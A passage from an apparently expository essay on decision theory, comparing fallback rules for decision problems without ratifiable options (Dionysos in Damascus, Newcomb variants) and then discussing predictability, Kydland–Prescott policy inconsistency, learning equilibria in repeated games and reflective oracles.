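Neither method helps when every option undermines itself. Schwarz lists several positions on these problems without settling on one. We can test them on his version of Death in Damascus, in which the man has a 40% chance of surviving if he firmly chooses either city and no chance if he remains undecided.

One position is that he faces a rational dilemma, so whatever he does is irrational. This is consistent, and it keeps the requirement that a rational choice be ratifiable. But it means that a firm choice and a fatal indecision are both irrational. We could add that some irrational choices are worse than others, but we would then need a rule for ranking them, and that rule would determine what he should choose. According to the encyclopedia, Arif Ahmed thinks Egan's analysis of Murder Lesion and similar cases is flawed because it makes every option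 irrational when extended to some other problems.

Alternatively, decision theory might require ratifiable choices only where there are some, and require nothing elsewhere. We then wouldn't call the man irrational for failing to do the impossible. But he would get no more help than before, and a theory with no requirements for his problem can't even require him to avoid indecision.

Another view is that the norms of rationality are indeterminate here, so going to Aleppo is neither determinately permitted nor determinately forbidden. An advantage of this view, which Schwarz doesn't develop, is that indecision is determinately forbidden if every reasonable way of making the norms precise ranks a firm choice above certain death, even though the status of each city is unsettled. But applying the view requires specifying those reasonable ways, which again means proposing rules for choosing among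 options that aren't ratifiable.

### Dionysos in Damascus

Schwarz's best test for such fallback rules is a case that has a ratifiable option. A man can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus or go to Homs. The god Dionysos has probably predicted his choice. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting there to involve the man in a somewhat unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities. Whatever Dionysos predicted, another god will torture the man if he goes to Homs.

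| | Forecast: Aleppo | Forecast: Damascus | Forecast: Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that Dionysos is never wrong. A man who goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus then gets −1, and a man who goes to Homs gets −20. If he settles on Aleppo or Damascus, he expects that the other of the two would have been better by 1. If he settles on Homs, he expects that either other city would have been worse by 5. Homs is therefore the only ratifiable city, although most people would think him crazy to go there.

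### A weaker requirement than ratifiability

In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) replaces ratifiability with a condition that at least one option always meets. Once an agent has settled on an option, another may look better. Weirich doesn't count this against her choice if repeatedly switching to a better-looking option could lead her back to it, because switching would then be futile.

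More exactly, there is a path from one option to another if she can get there by steps, each to an option that looks at least as good as her present one, supposing that she has settled on her present one. Option B *opposes* option A if B looks better than A supposing that she has settled on A, and there is no path from B back to A. The rule has two stages:

1. Discard every option that some other option opposes.
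2. Among the rest, take the option with the highest value given that she takes it. With an infallible forecaster, this is the option's payoff when the forecaster predicts it.

In a finite problem, at least one option always survives the first stage. Suppose the agent starts with any option and moves to another whenever that one opposes the option she is at. She can never return to an option she has left, because no path leads back to it. Since there are only finitely many options, she must eventually reach one that nothing opposes. Weirich (1988) also proves that a two-stage method of this kind yields a solution in every finite decision problem. The proof does not need Harper's assumption that agents can freely randomise.

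In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes looks better to someone who has settled on one, but taking one looks worse to someone who has settled on both, so nothing leads back. Taking both therefore opposes taking one, and the rule recommends taking both. In Dionysos in Damascus, Aleppo leads to Damascus and Damascus leads back to Aleppo, so neither opposes the other. Nothing opposes Homs either. All three cities therefore go on to the second stage, where Aleppo and Damascus tie at −1, ahead of Homs at −20.

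The rule's weakness is that it ignores how large the improvements are. Suppose we add a bag to Newcomb's problem. An infallible forecaster puts $1,001 in the bag if it predicts that the agent will take both boxes, and otherwise leaves the bag empty. If it predicts that she will take the bag, it puts $1 in the opaque box.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Forecast: bag |
|---|---|---|---|
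| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001 |
| Take the bag | $0 | $1,001 | $0 |

An agent who has settled on both boxes expects $1 more from the bag, and one who has settled on the bag expects $1 more from taking one box. This creates a path from both boxes back to one box, so two-boxing no longer rules out one-boxing and all three options pass the first stage. One-boxing then wins the second stage with $1,000,000. But taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more than taking one box, whatever was predicted. A causal theorist who takes both boxes in the original problem can hardly accept that adding an almost worthless bag should change her mind.

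### Ending deliberation in a state of belief

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. In his version of Psychopath Button, Johnny violates this maxim whichever option he decides on. If he decides to press, he concludes that he is probably a psychopath and regrets the decision. If he decides not to press, he becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath and wishes he had decided to press.

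Arntzenius answers that rational deliberation can end in a mixed decision, meaning a state of belief about what one will do, instead of a decision to do one thing. Johnny stops deliberating when he is about 10% confident that he will press, because both options then look equally good and he has nothing to regret. On this view, decision theory evaluates such beliefs and not the acts themselves. Arntzenius calls the view odd and says he isn't entirely convinced of it.

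In Dionysos in Damascus, if the man's confidence in each forecast matches his confidence that he will go to that city, three states of belief give him no reason to change.

| Confidence in Aleppo, Damascus, Homs | Value of the options he might take |
|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | −0.5 |
| 17%, 17%, 66% | −16.6 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | −20 |

The best of these states gives Homs zero probability. Gallow interprets Arntzenius as permitting any act that has a positive probability in one of the best states, so the man would be allowed to choose either Aleppo or Damascus. This gives him guidance on how to act, but it goes beyond a theory that doesn't evaluate acts.

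Joyce also thinks that deliberation can end in a balance of this kind. According to the encyclopedia, Arntzenius counts the fact that Johnny will regret pressing as a reason against it, but Joyce does not. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should settle on an option. That seems right if we want decision theory to guide action, since someone who has reached the ideal state of uncertainty about two cities still has to leave for one of them or stay at home.

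### News about the difference a choice makes

Gallow's own rule compares acts directly. He thinks the evidential standard wrongly rewards choices for good news about things the agent can't influence, such as whether a box is full. He also thinks the causal standard is mistaken to ignore what a choice reveals about how much good it will do. He recommends the option that gives the best news about the difference it makes.

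With two options, the agent supposes that she has settled on each in turn and asks how much better it is than the alternative. Using *U*(*B* ‖ *A*) as before for the causal value of *B* to someone who has settled on *A*, the strength of her reason to prefer *A* is

*N*(*A*, *B*) = [*U*(*A* ‖ *A*) − *U*(*B* ‖ *A*)] − [*U*(*B* ‖ *B*) − *U*(*A* ‖ *B*)].

One rule compares each option with the alternative, supposing that option is chosen, and favours the one that compares better. Suppose Death waits in the city where he predicts a man will be, and is right 90% of the time about people who stay in Damascus and 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo. Let surviving be worth 10. If the man settles on Aleppo, it is worth 4 and Damascus would be worth 6, a shortfall of 2. If he settles on Damascus, it is worth 1 and Aleppo would be worth 9, a shortfall of 8. Aleppo has the smaller shortfall,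 so he should go there. In Newcomb's problem the rule favours taking both boxes, because a two-boxer always gets $1,000 more than she would have got by taking one.

With more than two options, these reasons can form a circle. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent has a reason of strength 115 to prefer box P to box Q, one of strength 80 to prefer Q to R, and one of strength 15 to prefer R to P. In his procedure, which he took from a method of counting votes, she accepts reasons strongest first and discards any that would complete a circle. She keeps the first two and takes P. When equally strong reasons leave the order open, an option is permissible if it comes out on top under some consistent way of breaking the ties.

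For Dionysos in Damascus, Aleppo and Damascus are equally good, so we can compare Homs with either. Someone who goes to Aleppo does 9 better than he would have done in Homs (−1 against −10). Someone who goes to Homs does 5 better than he would have done in Aleppo (−20 against −25). Since 9 is greater than 5, the rule favours Aleppo or Damascus.

In reply to Schwarz, Gallow changed the −25s in the table to −30. Someone who goes to Homs now does 10 better than he would have done in Aleppo, while someone who goes to Aleppo does only 9 better than he would have done in Homs, so on Gallow's view the man should go to Homs. The two margins would be equal at −29. Gallow accepts this result because he thinks rational choice is about making the world better, even if the choice is evidence that the world is terrible. But a man who goes to Aleppo still gets −1 and a man who goes to Homs still gets −20,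 so anyone who thought it crazy to choose torture at −25 will probably think the same at −30.

One attraction of the rule is that it still favours taking both boxes in the problem with the bag, since it takes account of the size of each improvement. Another is that it favours the $40 envelope over the Frustrater's boxes, which many people think is the right choice. With the earlier figures, someone who takes the envelope expects a box would have paid $10 more, while someone who takes a box expects the envelope would have paid $32.50 more.

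The rule can also make surprising recommendations. The encyclopedia reports Spencer's objection that it sometimes forbids the option an agent is going to take, even when that option has better prospects than all the others. Gallow's example of a fairy godmother seems to be such a case. She predicts whether you will go to Damascus or Aleppo and leaves a cake in that city. She is right about 90% of the people who go to Damascus and 60% of those who go to Aleppo. If you are certain that you will go to Aleppo, the cake is more likely to be there. The rule still tells you to go to Damascus, because the people who go there have a larger advantage over going to the other city.

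The rule can even recommend an option that is worse than another in every possible state. In a case from Spencer and Wells, the agent points to a black or a white box and gets its contents. The Frustrater has put $100 in whichever box she expects the agent not to choose. She always predicts correctly if the agent points with the left hand, but only half the time if the agent points with the right. Using the right hand costs $1, so pointing to the same box with the left hand is always $1 better. Yet people who use their left hand get nothing, while people who use their right get $49 on average.

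Gallow's rule recommends the right hand. The agent has a reason of strength 98 to prefer either right-hand option to pointing at the other box with the left hand, and a reason of strength only 2 to use the left hand rather than the right for the same box. These reasons form a circle, so she has to disregard a weak one. Gallow compares the case to naming a number of days to spend in heaven, where the agent also can't avoid passing up something she has a reason to prefer. His verdict is plausible, but it means giving up the general dominance principle that most causal theorists use to argue for two-boxing. By his own theorem about stable theories, the rule also violates the Sure Thing Principle.

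### Ranking groups of options first

Schwarz suggests comparing groups of options before comparing the options within them. Single options and the whole list also count as groups. The value of a group is the average value of its members. A group is ratifiable if, supposing the agent will choose from it, no other group looks better. The agent finds the best ratifiable group and discards everything outside it. If she can then be in a stable state of indecision between the remaining options, that state is the answer. Otherwise, she may take any of them.

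In Dionysos in Damascus, if the man thinks he is equally likely to go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, he values each at −0.5 and Homs at −10, so the pair of Aleppo and Damascus is ratifiable. Homs is ratifiable alone, but it is worth only −20, so he should discard it. If Dionysos can foresee how the man's indecision ends, no state of indecision between Aleppo and Damascus is stable, so the man may firmly choose either.

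This matches the intuition that the man should avoid Homs and can choose either of the other two cities. But the result depends on how likely he thinks each member of the group is, which is easy to miss when the two cities are so alike. In Skyrms's three-shell game, the ratifiable first shell pays only 10 cents. If the forecaster expected the second shell, the second holds $10 and the third $100. If it expected the third, the second holds $200 and the third $20. If we treat the second and third shells as equally likely, the second is worth $105 and the third $60. The pair is then worth less than the second shell alone, so it isn't ratifiable. No other group with more than one member is ratifiable either, so the agent is left with the first shell's 10 cents.

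If she instead thinks the second shell is twice as likely as the third, as in the ratifiable mixed choice described earlier, the two are equally good and the pair is ratifiable. Schwarz, whose proposal is brief, doesn't specify which probabilities to use. The other rules avoid the 10 cents but differ about the rest. Weirich recommends the third shell, which pays $20 when the forecaster predicts it, compared with $10 for the second. Gallow's rule favours the second, because taking it means missing out on $90, compared with $180 for the third.

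### Whether the only ratifiable option should win

The rules largely agree about Dionysos in Damascus, as the following table shows.

| Rule | Gas worth −25 | Gas worth −30 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only ratifiable outright choices | Homs | Homs |
| Weirich: discard opposed options, then take the best | Aleppo or Damascus | Aleppo or Damascus |
| Arntzenius: end in the best stable state of belief | Evenly divided between Aleppo and Damascus | Evenly divided between Aleppo and Damascus |
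| Gallow: take the best news about the difference made | Aleppo or Damascus | Homs |
| Schwarz: rank groups first | Aleppo or Damascus | Aleppo or Damascus |

Schwarz takes the case for Homs seriously because it resembles the defence of two-boxing. The man can say that Dionysos has predicted that he is rational and has already prepared the gas. He wishes Dionysos had thought him irrational, since he would then have had better options. As things are, he can only choose between torture in Homs and death elsewhere.

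The analogy with Newcomb's problem is weaker than it looks, because taking both boxes is better whatever the forecaster predicted, while Homs is better only if Dionysos predicted Homs. A man who considers the other two cities equally likely will find Homs best only once he is more than about 66% confident that he is going there. His confidence that he will choose Homs is therefore part of his reason for choosing it, and he doesn't have that reason until he starts leaning that way.

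If we remove Homs from the list, neither remaining city is ratifiable, and a theory that gives no verdict in such cases would leave him free to go to either. Putting Homs back would then require him to go there and be tortured, even though Homs is worse than both other cities unless Dionysos predicted it. It is hard to see why an option should become compulsory merely because the others fail a test, when he was free to ignore their failure without Homs on the list.

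Stability is also not always a sign of a good choice. Schwarz thinks, without being certain, that choosing Homs is the only equilibrium, and says that no stable state of indecision leans less than 60% towards it. But by his own test, a state that leans only 10% towards Homs seems to be stable. Suppose the man leans 45% towards Aleppo, 45% towards Damascus and 10% towards Homs, and Dionysos always foresees how his indecision will end. Remaining undecided is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−20) = −2.9. A firm choice of Aleppo or Damascus would be worth 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−25) = −2.95, and a firm choice of Homs −11, so he has no reason to leave this state. It is stable only because he accepts a one in ten chance of going to Homs, and he would get −1 if he firmly chose either of the other cities.

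Ratifiability still matters, because it identifies choices that the agent won't have reason to regret as soon as she makes them. But avoiding this regret can leave her worse off than accepting it, as in the case of Homs. The man in Aleppo wishes he had stayed in Damascus, which would have saved him 1, but he is still 19 better off than the man in Homs, who has no such wish.

| Kind of failure | Rule | What it costs |
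|---|---|---|
| Several options tie | Pick any of them | Others may be unable to predict the choice, and in an unstable decision a predictable habit of picking destroys the tie |
| Payoffs approach a limit that no policy reaches | Settle for a policy within a stated distance | A better policy was available, and one too close to a jump is risky |
| Payoffs grow without limit | Set a target | Nothing in the problem determines the target |
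| Every option undermines itself | Call it a dilemma | Condemns a reasonable choice along with a disastrous one |
| | Let the theory be silent | Gives no guidance, even against disastrous options |
| | Treat permission as indeterminate | Needs an account of which ways of settling it are reasonable |
| | Weirich's two stages | Ignores the size of improvements, so a trivial extra option can reverse the result |
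| | Arntzenius's state of belief | Evaluates what the agent believes, not what she does |
| | Gallow's news about the difference made | Can recommend an option that is worse than another in every state |
| | Schwarz's groups | Depends on how likely each member of a group is, which the proposal leaves open |

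## What others can expect of the agent

An observer can sometimes work out what an agent will do without knowing anything about her past behaviour. Suppose the observer knows her options, beliefs and values, and the standard she uses to rank options. If she is rational and exactly one option is best by that standard, she will take it. In Newcomb's problem, anyone who knows that she follows the causal standard can deduce that she will take both boxes, since that option ranks first whatever she thinks the forecast was. A forecaster who makes this deduction will correctly predict her choice and leave the opaque box empty.

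Knowing only that the agent is rational would not be enough to predict her choice reliably, because philosophers disagree about which standard a rational agent follows. If an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that she follows the causal standard and a 40% chance that she follows the evidential one, the best prediction is that she will take both boxes, but it has only a 60% chance of being right.

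### When rationality leaves the choice open

The deduction fails if options tie, as one-boxing and two-boxing do on the evidential standard when the forecaster's accuracy is exactly at the threshold. The observer then knows only that the agent will take one of the tied options, and needs other evidence to predict which, such as a habit of taking the envelope on the left. The agent would lose nothing by dropping the habit, so the observer can't infer from her interests that she will keep it.

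If no policy is best, an observer can't predict that the agent will adopt the best one. But suppose the observer knows that, in the threshold version of Newcomb's problem, she will settle for any policy within $1 of the limit. Her probability of one-boxing must then be above 0.5 and no higher than 0.501. A forecaster can therefore tell that it should fill the box, but a prediction of her choice has at most a 50.1% chance of being right. Likewise, an observer who deduces that an agent's best policy is to toss a fair coin still can't tell which option the agent will take.

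### When the best choice depends on what others expect

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who doubted that accurate economic forecasts were possible, illustrated a different difficulty with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can board a ship to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty follows to kill him. The train stops only at Canterbury on the way. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty works this out, he will stop at Canterbury, and Holmes should stay on the train. Each further step reverses the conclusion, so neither man can decide where to get off by reasoning further.

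In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past. His choice succeeds because Moriarty doesn't anticipate it. If both men reasoned perfectly and each knew that the other did, neither could count on the other to stop reasoning too soon.

Game theorists study the same structure in matching pennies. Two players each choose a side of a penny, and the first player wins if the sides match. The first player's payoff comes first in each cell.

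| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First player: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If everyone expects the first player to choose heads with a probability above 1/2, the second player should choose tails. But the first player can work that out and should also choose tails, which contradicts the expectation. An expectation below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent expectation is that each player chooses heads with probability 1/2, which is a fixed point, like a published election forecast that comes true.

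At that point, heads and tails are equally good for both players, so neither has a reason to toss a coin. A player could follow a strict pattern, as long as the opponent can't detect it. The probability of 1/2 describes what the opponent can expect, not necessarily how the player chooses.

What others can expect of an agent may depend more on their own interests than on the agent's. Suppose escaping at Dover is worth 2 to Holmes, because he can then reach the Continent, and escaping at Canterbury is worth 1. Moriarty cares only about catching him. Holmes is indifferent between the stations if Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 2/3, because the expected value of Dover (2 × 1/3) then equals that of Canterbury (1 × 2/3). Moriarty is indifferent only if Holmes is equally likely to be at either station. Making Dover more attractive to Holmes therefore raises the probability with which he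 should expect Moriarty there, but Moriarty should still expect Holmes to be equally likely to be at either station.

The man in Damascus also valued survival at 2 in one city and 1 in the other, but his ratifiable policy was to choose the better city with probability 2/3. His result differs from Holmes's because we assumed that Death matches the man's probabilities, whereas Moriarty goes wherever he has the best chance of catching Holmes. To know what to expect of the agent, we need to know whether the forecaster follows a fixed response rule or pursues a goal.

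There can also be several consistent expectations. If a forecaster puts $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects an agent to take, she will take the box it expects. Both expectations are equilibria, and the forecaster can't tell from her rationality alone which one to hold. In general, if an agent who follows the causal standard is sure that someone has correctly predicted an outright choice, she will make that choice only if it is ratifiable. Newcomb's problem has one ratifiable outright choice, the $100 problem has two, and Death in Damascus has none.

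### A forecaster who wants to be right

Most statements of Newcomb's problem stipulate how accurate the forecaster is. In Weber's model, described earlier, the forecaster wants to be right and can work out in advance what the agent will do. Let *s* be the probability the agent gives to the forecaster being able to see her choice and change the contents of the opaque box. Taking one box gains her the large prize *M* with probability *s* and costs her the small prize *K* for certain. If she cares only about expected money, she therefore takes one box when *sM* is at least *K*.

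To succeed, the forecaster needs to know whether *s* is above *K*/*M*, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes, but it doesn't need a past record or a detailed simulation of the agent. Even if it knew nothing about *s* and considered every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, it could fill the box for everyone and be right 99.9% of the time.

If the agent likes risk, the forecaster may no longer be able to guarantee that it is right. Suppose, for example, that the prizes are 10 and 5, the agent values a sum of money at its square, and *s* is 0.4.

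| Contents at the start | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 25 |
| Full | 100 | 0.6 × 225 + 0.4 × 25 = 145 |

If she expects the box to start empty, she takes one box, hoping the forecaster will be able to fill it. If she expects it to start full, she takes both, gambling that the forecaster won't be able to empty it. Either way, the forecaster's initial choice will be wrong unless it gets the chance to change the contents. With these prizes, this happens for any *s* between 0.25 and 0.625. Like Holmes and Moriarty, the players have no credible equilibrium in pure strategies.

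The forecaster could threaten never to fill the box. The agent would then take both boxes, and the prediction would be right. But if the forecaster saw her take one box, it would rather fill the box than be wrong, so she has no reason to believe the threat. Weber concludes that the forecaster would want to randomise, which means it can't always be right. Perfect accuracy therefore depended on the agent's attitude to risk as well as on the forecaster's wish to be right.

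### A best policy that nobody expects

Even if one policy is best, others may have good reason not to expect the agent to choose it. Weber reports that Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982) and Broome (1989) compared a government's choice of policy to Newcomb's problem. In Broome's example, a government decides whether to expand the money supply, and the public tries to anticipate the decision.

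| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government does not expand | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
| Government expands | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

The outcomes are ranked as in Newcomb's table, with refraining from expansion corresponding to taking one box. Expanding is better in each column, but the government does better by refraining if the public correctly anticipates its decision.

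Kydland and Prescott (1977) present a well-known result about this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They call a policy consistent if each decision is best when the policymaker makes it, given what has already happened and that she will make later decisions in the same way. Their main claim is that the best policy is often inconsistent.

For a numerical example, let *i* be inflation and *e* the inflation that the public expects, both in percentage points. The policymaker wants to minimise

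(*i* − *e* − 1)² + *i*².

The first term is the loss from missing her unemployment target, and the second is the loss from inflation itself. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, so if prices rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper and employers hire more people. In this example, she reaches her target only if inflation is one point higher than the public expected. Apart from a factor of one half, the formula is a special case of the one in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004).

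If the public has already formed its expectation, she does best to choose *i* = (1 + *e*)/2.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding promise holds inflation at zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The public trusts a promise that doesn't bind her | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The public anticipates what she will do | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| She keeps inflation at zero although nobody expects it | 1 | 0 | 4 |

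When the public's expectation is correct, *i* = *e*, so the loss is 1 + *i*² and zero inflation is best. But if the public expects zero and no promise binds her, she can cut her loss from 1 to 0.5 by choosing inflation of 0.5. The public can anticipate this, but if it expects 0.5, she will choose 0.75, and if it expects 0.75, she will choose 0.875. Her best choice is always (1 + *e*)/2, so the only expectation that comes true is 1. Her loss is then 2, and unemployment is no lower than it would have been with zero inflation.

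This happens because the public acts on an expectation that the policymaker's later choice can no longer influence. Kydland and Prescott emphasise that it doesn't happen because she is short-sighted, and it doesn't require a conflict between her goals and the public's. They give the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. If people do build there, protecting the houses is worth the cost. People who know this build houses, and the government then constructs the dams. A law against building, or a binding refusal to protect the houses, would prevent this.

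The argument assumes that the policymaker uses the causal standard and treats the public's expectation as fixed when she chooses. If she used the policy standard, she would count the public's response to her policy and choose zero inflation. A public that knew she used the policy standard would rightly expect zero. But a policymaker who used the causal standard would also want the public to believe she used the policy standard, so the public can't rely on her word. It would need evidence of how she makes decisions.

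Such evidence may come from repeated decisions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes later work in which policymakers keep inflation low to protect their reputation. Suppose the public expects zero inflation until the policymaker chooses something else, and expects 1 forever afterwards. If she breaks her promise, she gains 0.5 once and loses 1 in every later period. Keeping it is better if she gives each period at least a third as much weight as the one before. Zero inflation is then a consistent expectation, but so is inflation of 1 in every period.

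Another remedy, which Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985, is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker in our example gives the second term four times as much weight as the public does, the only expectation that comes true is 0.25. By the public's standard, the loss is then 1 + 0.25² = 1.0625 instead of 2. The remedy changes which policy the person in charge can be tempted to choose, and it helps only if the public knows about the appointment and expects it to last.

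### Learning what another agent will do

An equilibrium shows which expectations could be right, but not how agents would come to hold them. They might learn them by playing against each other repeatedly. Each agent starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the strategies the others might be using, and revises it after seeing what the others do. In every round, each agent takes the action that is best given her current beliefs.

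Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this can lead to equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain the conditions in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The players repeat one game forever and observe each other's actions. Each knows her own payoffs, though not necessarily anyone else's, and thinks the others choose their strategies independently. Each player's prior must also contain a grain of truth, meaning it gives some positive probability to what the other players really do. Under these conditions, with probability 1, play eventually comes close to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing her strategy. We can make ε as small as we like, but play may then take longer to get that close.

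For example, suppose a player thinks there is a 1% chance that her opponent always chooses heads and a 99% chance that he tosses a fair coin. If he does always choose heads, then after ten rounds she is about 91% sure of it, and gives heads about a 96% chance on the next round. If she had started out certain that he was tossing a fair coin, she would still give heads a 50% chance after a million rounds. Learning takes longer when the grain of truth is small, and may never happen without one.

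This condition is hard to meet because the other players are also learning and responding. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small case where it holds. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each expects the other to cooperate until some round, or until somebody defects, and then to defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the possible rounds, her best reply is a strategy of the same form. Both priors therefore contain a grain of truth, and the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

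The property disappears if the players also consider tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. The best reply may now be a strategy that neither player thought possible. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because an agent who predicts others and responds optimally usually has to be more powerful than whatever she predicts. Adding her strategy to the list of those considered possible gives her more to predict, so her best reply may fall outside the list again. A list of every possible strategy would solve this problem, but it is too large for any prior to give each strategy a positive probability.

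### Why rational players may fail to learn

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that several reasonable demands on such a list conflict. His result applies to games like matching pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others, and where players do better by knowing their opponent's move than by revealing their own. As Wyeth and colleagues state it, no set of strategies can have all of these properties:

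- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The set includes simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set includes one that never randomises and only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player has a nearly best reply within the set.

Matching pennies shows why they conflict. Suppose the player who wants to match uses a nearly best reply from the set. The set then includes a strategy that doesn't randomise and in each round picks a side she has a fair chance of picking, as well as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If her opponent uses the swapped strategy, she has at least a fixed chance of losing in each round. But his strategy doesn't randomise, so if she learned to predict it, she could win almost every round. So either she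 fails to learn to predict it or her reply isn't nearly best.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, reach a similar conclusion for players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs. They show that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on her prediction, her opponent sees what she does and may change his behaviour in a way that makes the prediction wrong. In a positive fraction of rounds, the probability she predicts differs substantially from the true one.

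Wyeth and colleagues use the game of matching pennies to explain the difficulty. Suppose a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, is added to each payoff. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, which has zero probability, so she chooses one side. If her opponent could predict her choice, he would exploit it, and she would then have a reason to choose differently. So at least one of them must fail to predict the other or fail to act rationally.

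Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies only if the players' priors contain a grain of truth. The impossibility results show that such priors may be hard to find, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Oracles that randomise

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that meets the condition. Their approach deals with an obstacle that also came up in Scriven's argument about agents who work out their own forecast. If each player's program finds the best reply by simulating the other's, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned.

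A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, without running them. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, given a certain input, outputs 1 with a probability above *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. The program being asked about may itself consult the oracle, so the oracle must give correct answers about programs whose behaviour depends on those answers.

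This would be impossible if the oracle could never randomise. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. This is the only solution, just as 1/2 is the only consistent expectation in matching pennies.

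The oracle must also handle programs that run forever without producing an output. It treats them as if they had produced one, dividing the probability of running forever between the outputs 0 and 1. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can satisfy all these requirements at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, A and B. Suppose their values lie between 0 and 1. She constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

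(value of A − value of B + 1)/2,

and asks whether this probability is above 1/2. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and she takes A. If B is worth more, the oracle answers no and she takes B. If they are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, but either choice is then optimal.

The agent has no reason to favour the probabilities the oracle uses to break a tie, but they matter because others are trying to predict her. In matching pennies, the oracle has to break both players' ties so that each chooses heads half the time, since any other probability would give the opponent a reason to prefer heads or tails. Leike and colleagues prove that with such an oracle, every multi-player environment a computer could simulate has a set of policies that are each optimal given the others. These policies remain optimal after any sequence of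 events, including sequences that never occur.

This result assumes that the players know each other's policies. For players who must learn them, the researchers consider every strategy that a program can follow with the oracle's help. This set includes every strategy an ordinary program could follow. It also includes an optimal reply for an agent whose prior covers the whole set, so such agents can assign positive probability to each other's strategies.

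Nachbar's impossibility result doesn't apply to the set because it doesn't have all the properties on his list. The set includes a strategy that goes through all possible programs and, in each round, uses the oracle to do the opposite of what the next program would do. No deterministic strategy in the set can always take an action that this strategy takes with positive probability.

Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the set contains only countably many strategies, so we can't add arbitrary random amounts to the payoffs. The oracle can also influence a player's beliefs enough to make her exactly indifferent between two actions.

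### When the players must also learn the game

If the players don't know what game they are playing, even a grain of truth may not be enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players who play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but each starts out nearly certain that if it changed its pattern, it would get nothing ever again, so neither tries anything else or discovers its mistake.

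Agents can avoid this by exploring. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a possible environment at random, with probabilities given by her current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1, even if they start without knowing the game.

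The players may still never learn what the others would have done in situations that didn't arise, which matters for some forecasts. With transparent boxes, for instance, a forecaster may need to know what the agent would do if she found the box full, even if she always finds it empty.

Wyeth and colleagues extend and correct the 2016 work. They say it didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They construct a single strategy that represents a player's uncertainty about all the others in the set, and show that this strategy is also in the set. Players who start with these beliefs and always reply optimally then meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. The players don't need to know that their opponents learn in the same way, as the earlier paper had claimed.

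In matching pennies, such players come close to choosing each side half the time if they care mostly about the current round. This is surprising because an agent who maximises expected value never has to randomise. Each player ends up with nearly correct probabilities for the other's next move, but still guesses that move correctly only about half the time.

Nobody can build a reflective oracle exactly, since no program can compute all its answers. Some of these oracles are "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the right answers, but there is no general way to tell how close the latest estimate is. The convergence theorems don't establish how many rounds the players need, and they don't apply to someone who meets a forecaster only once. They also don't determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the prisoner's dilemma example, whether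 the players end up cooperating or defecting depends on their initial beliefs.

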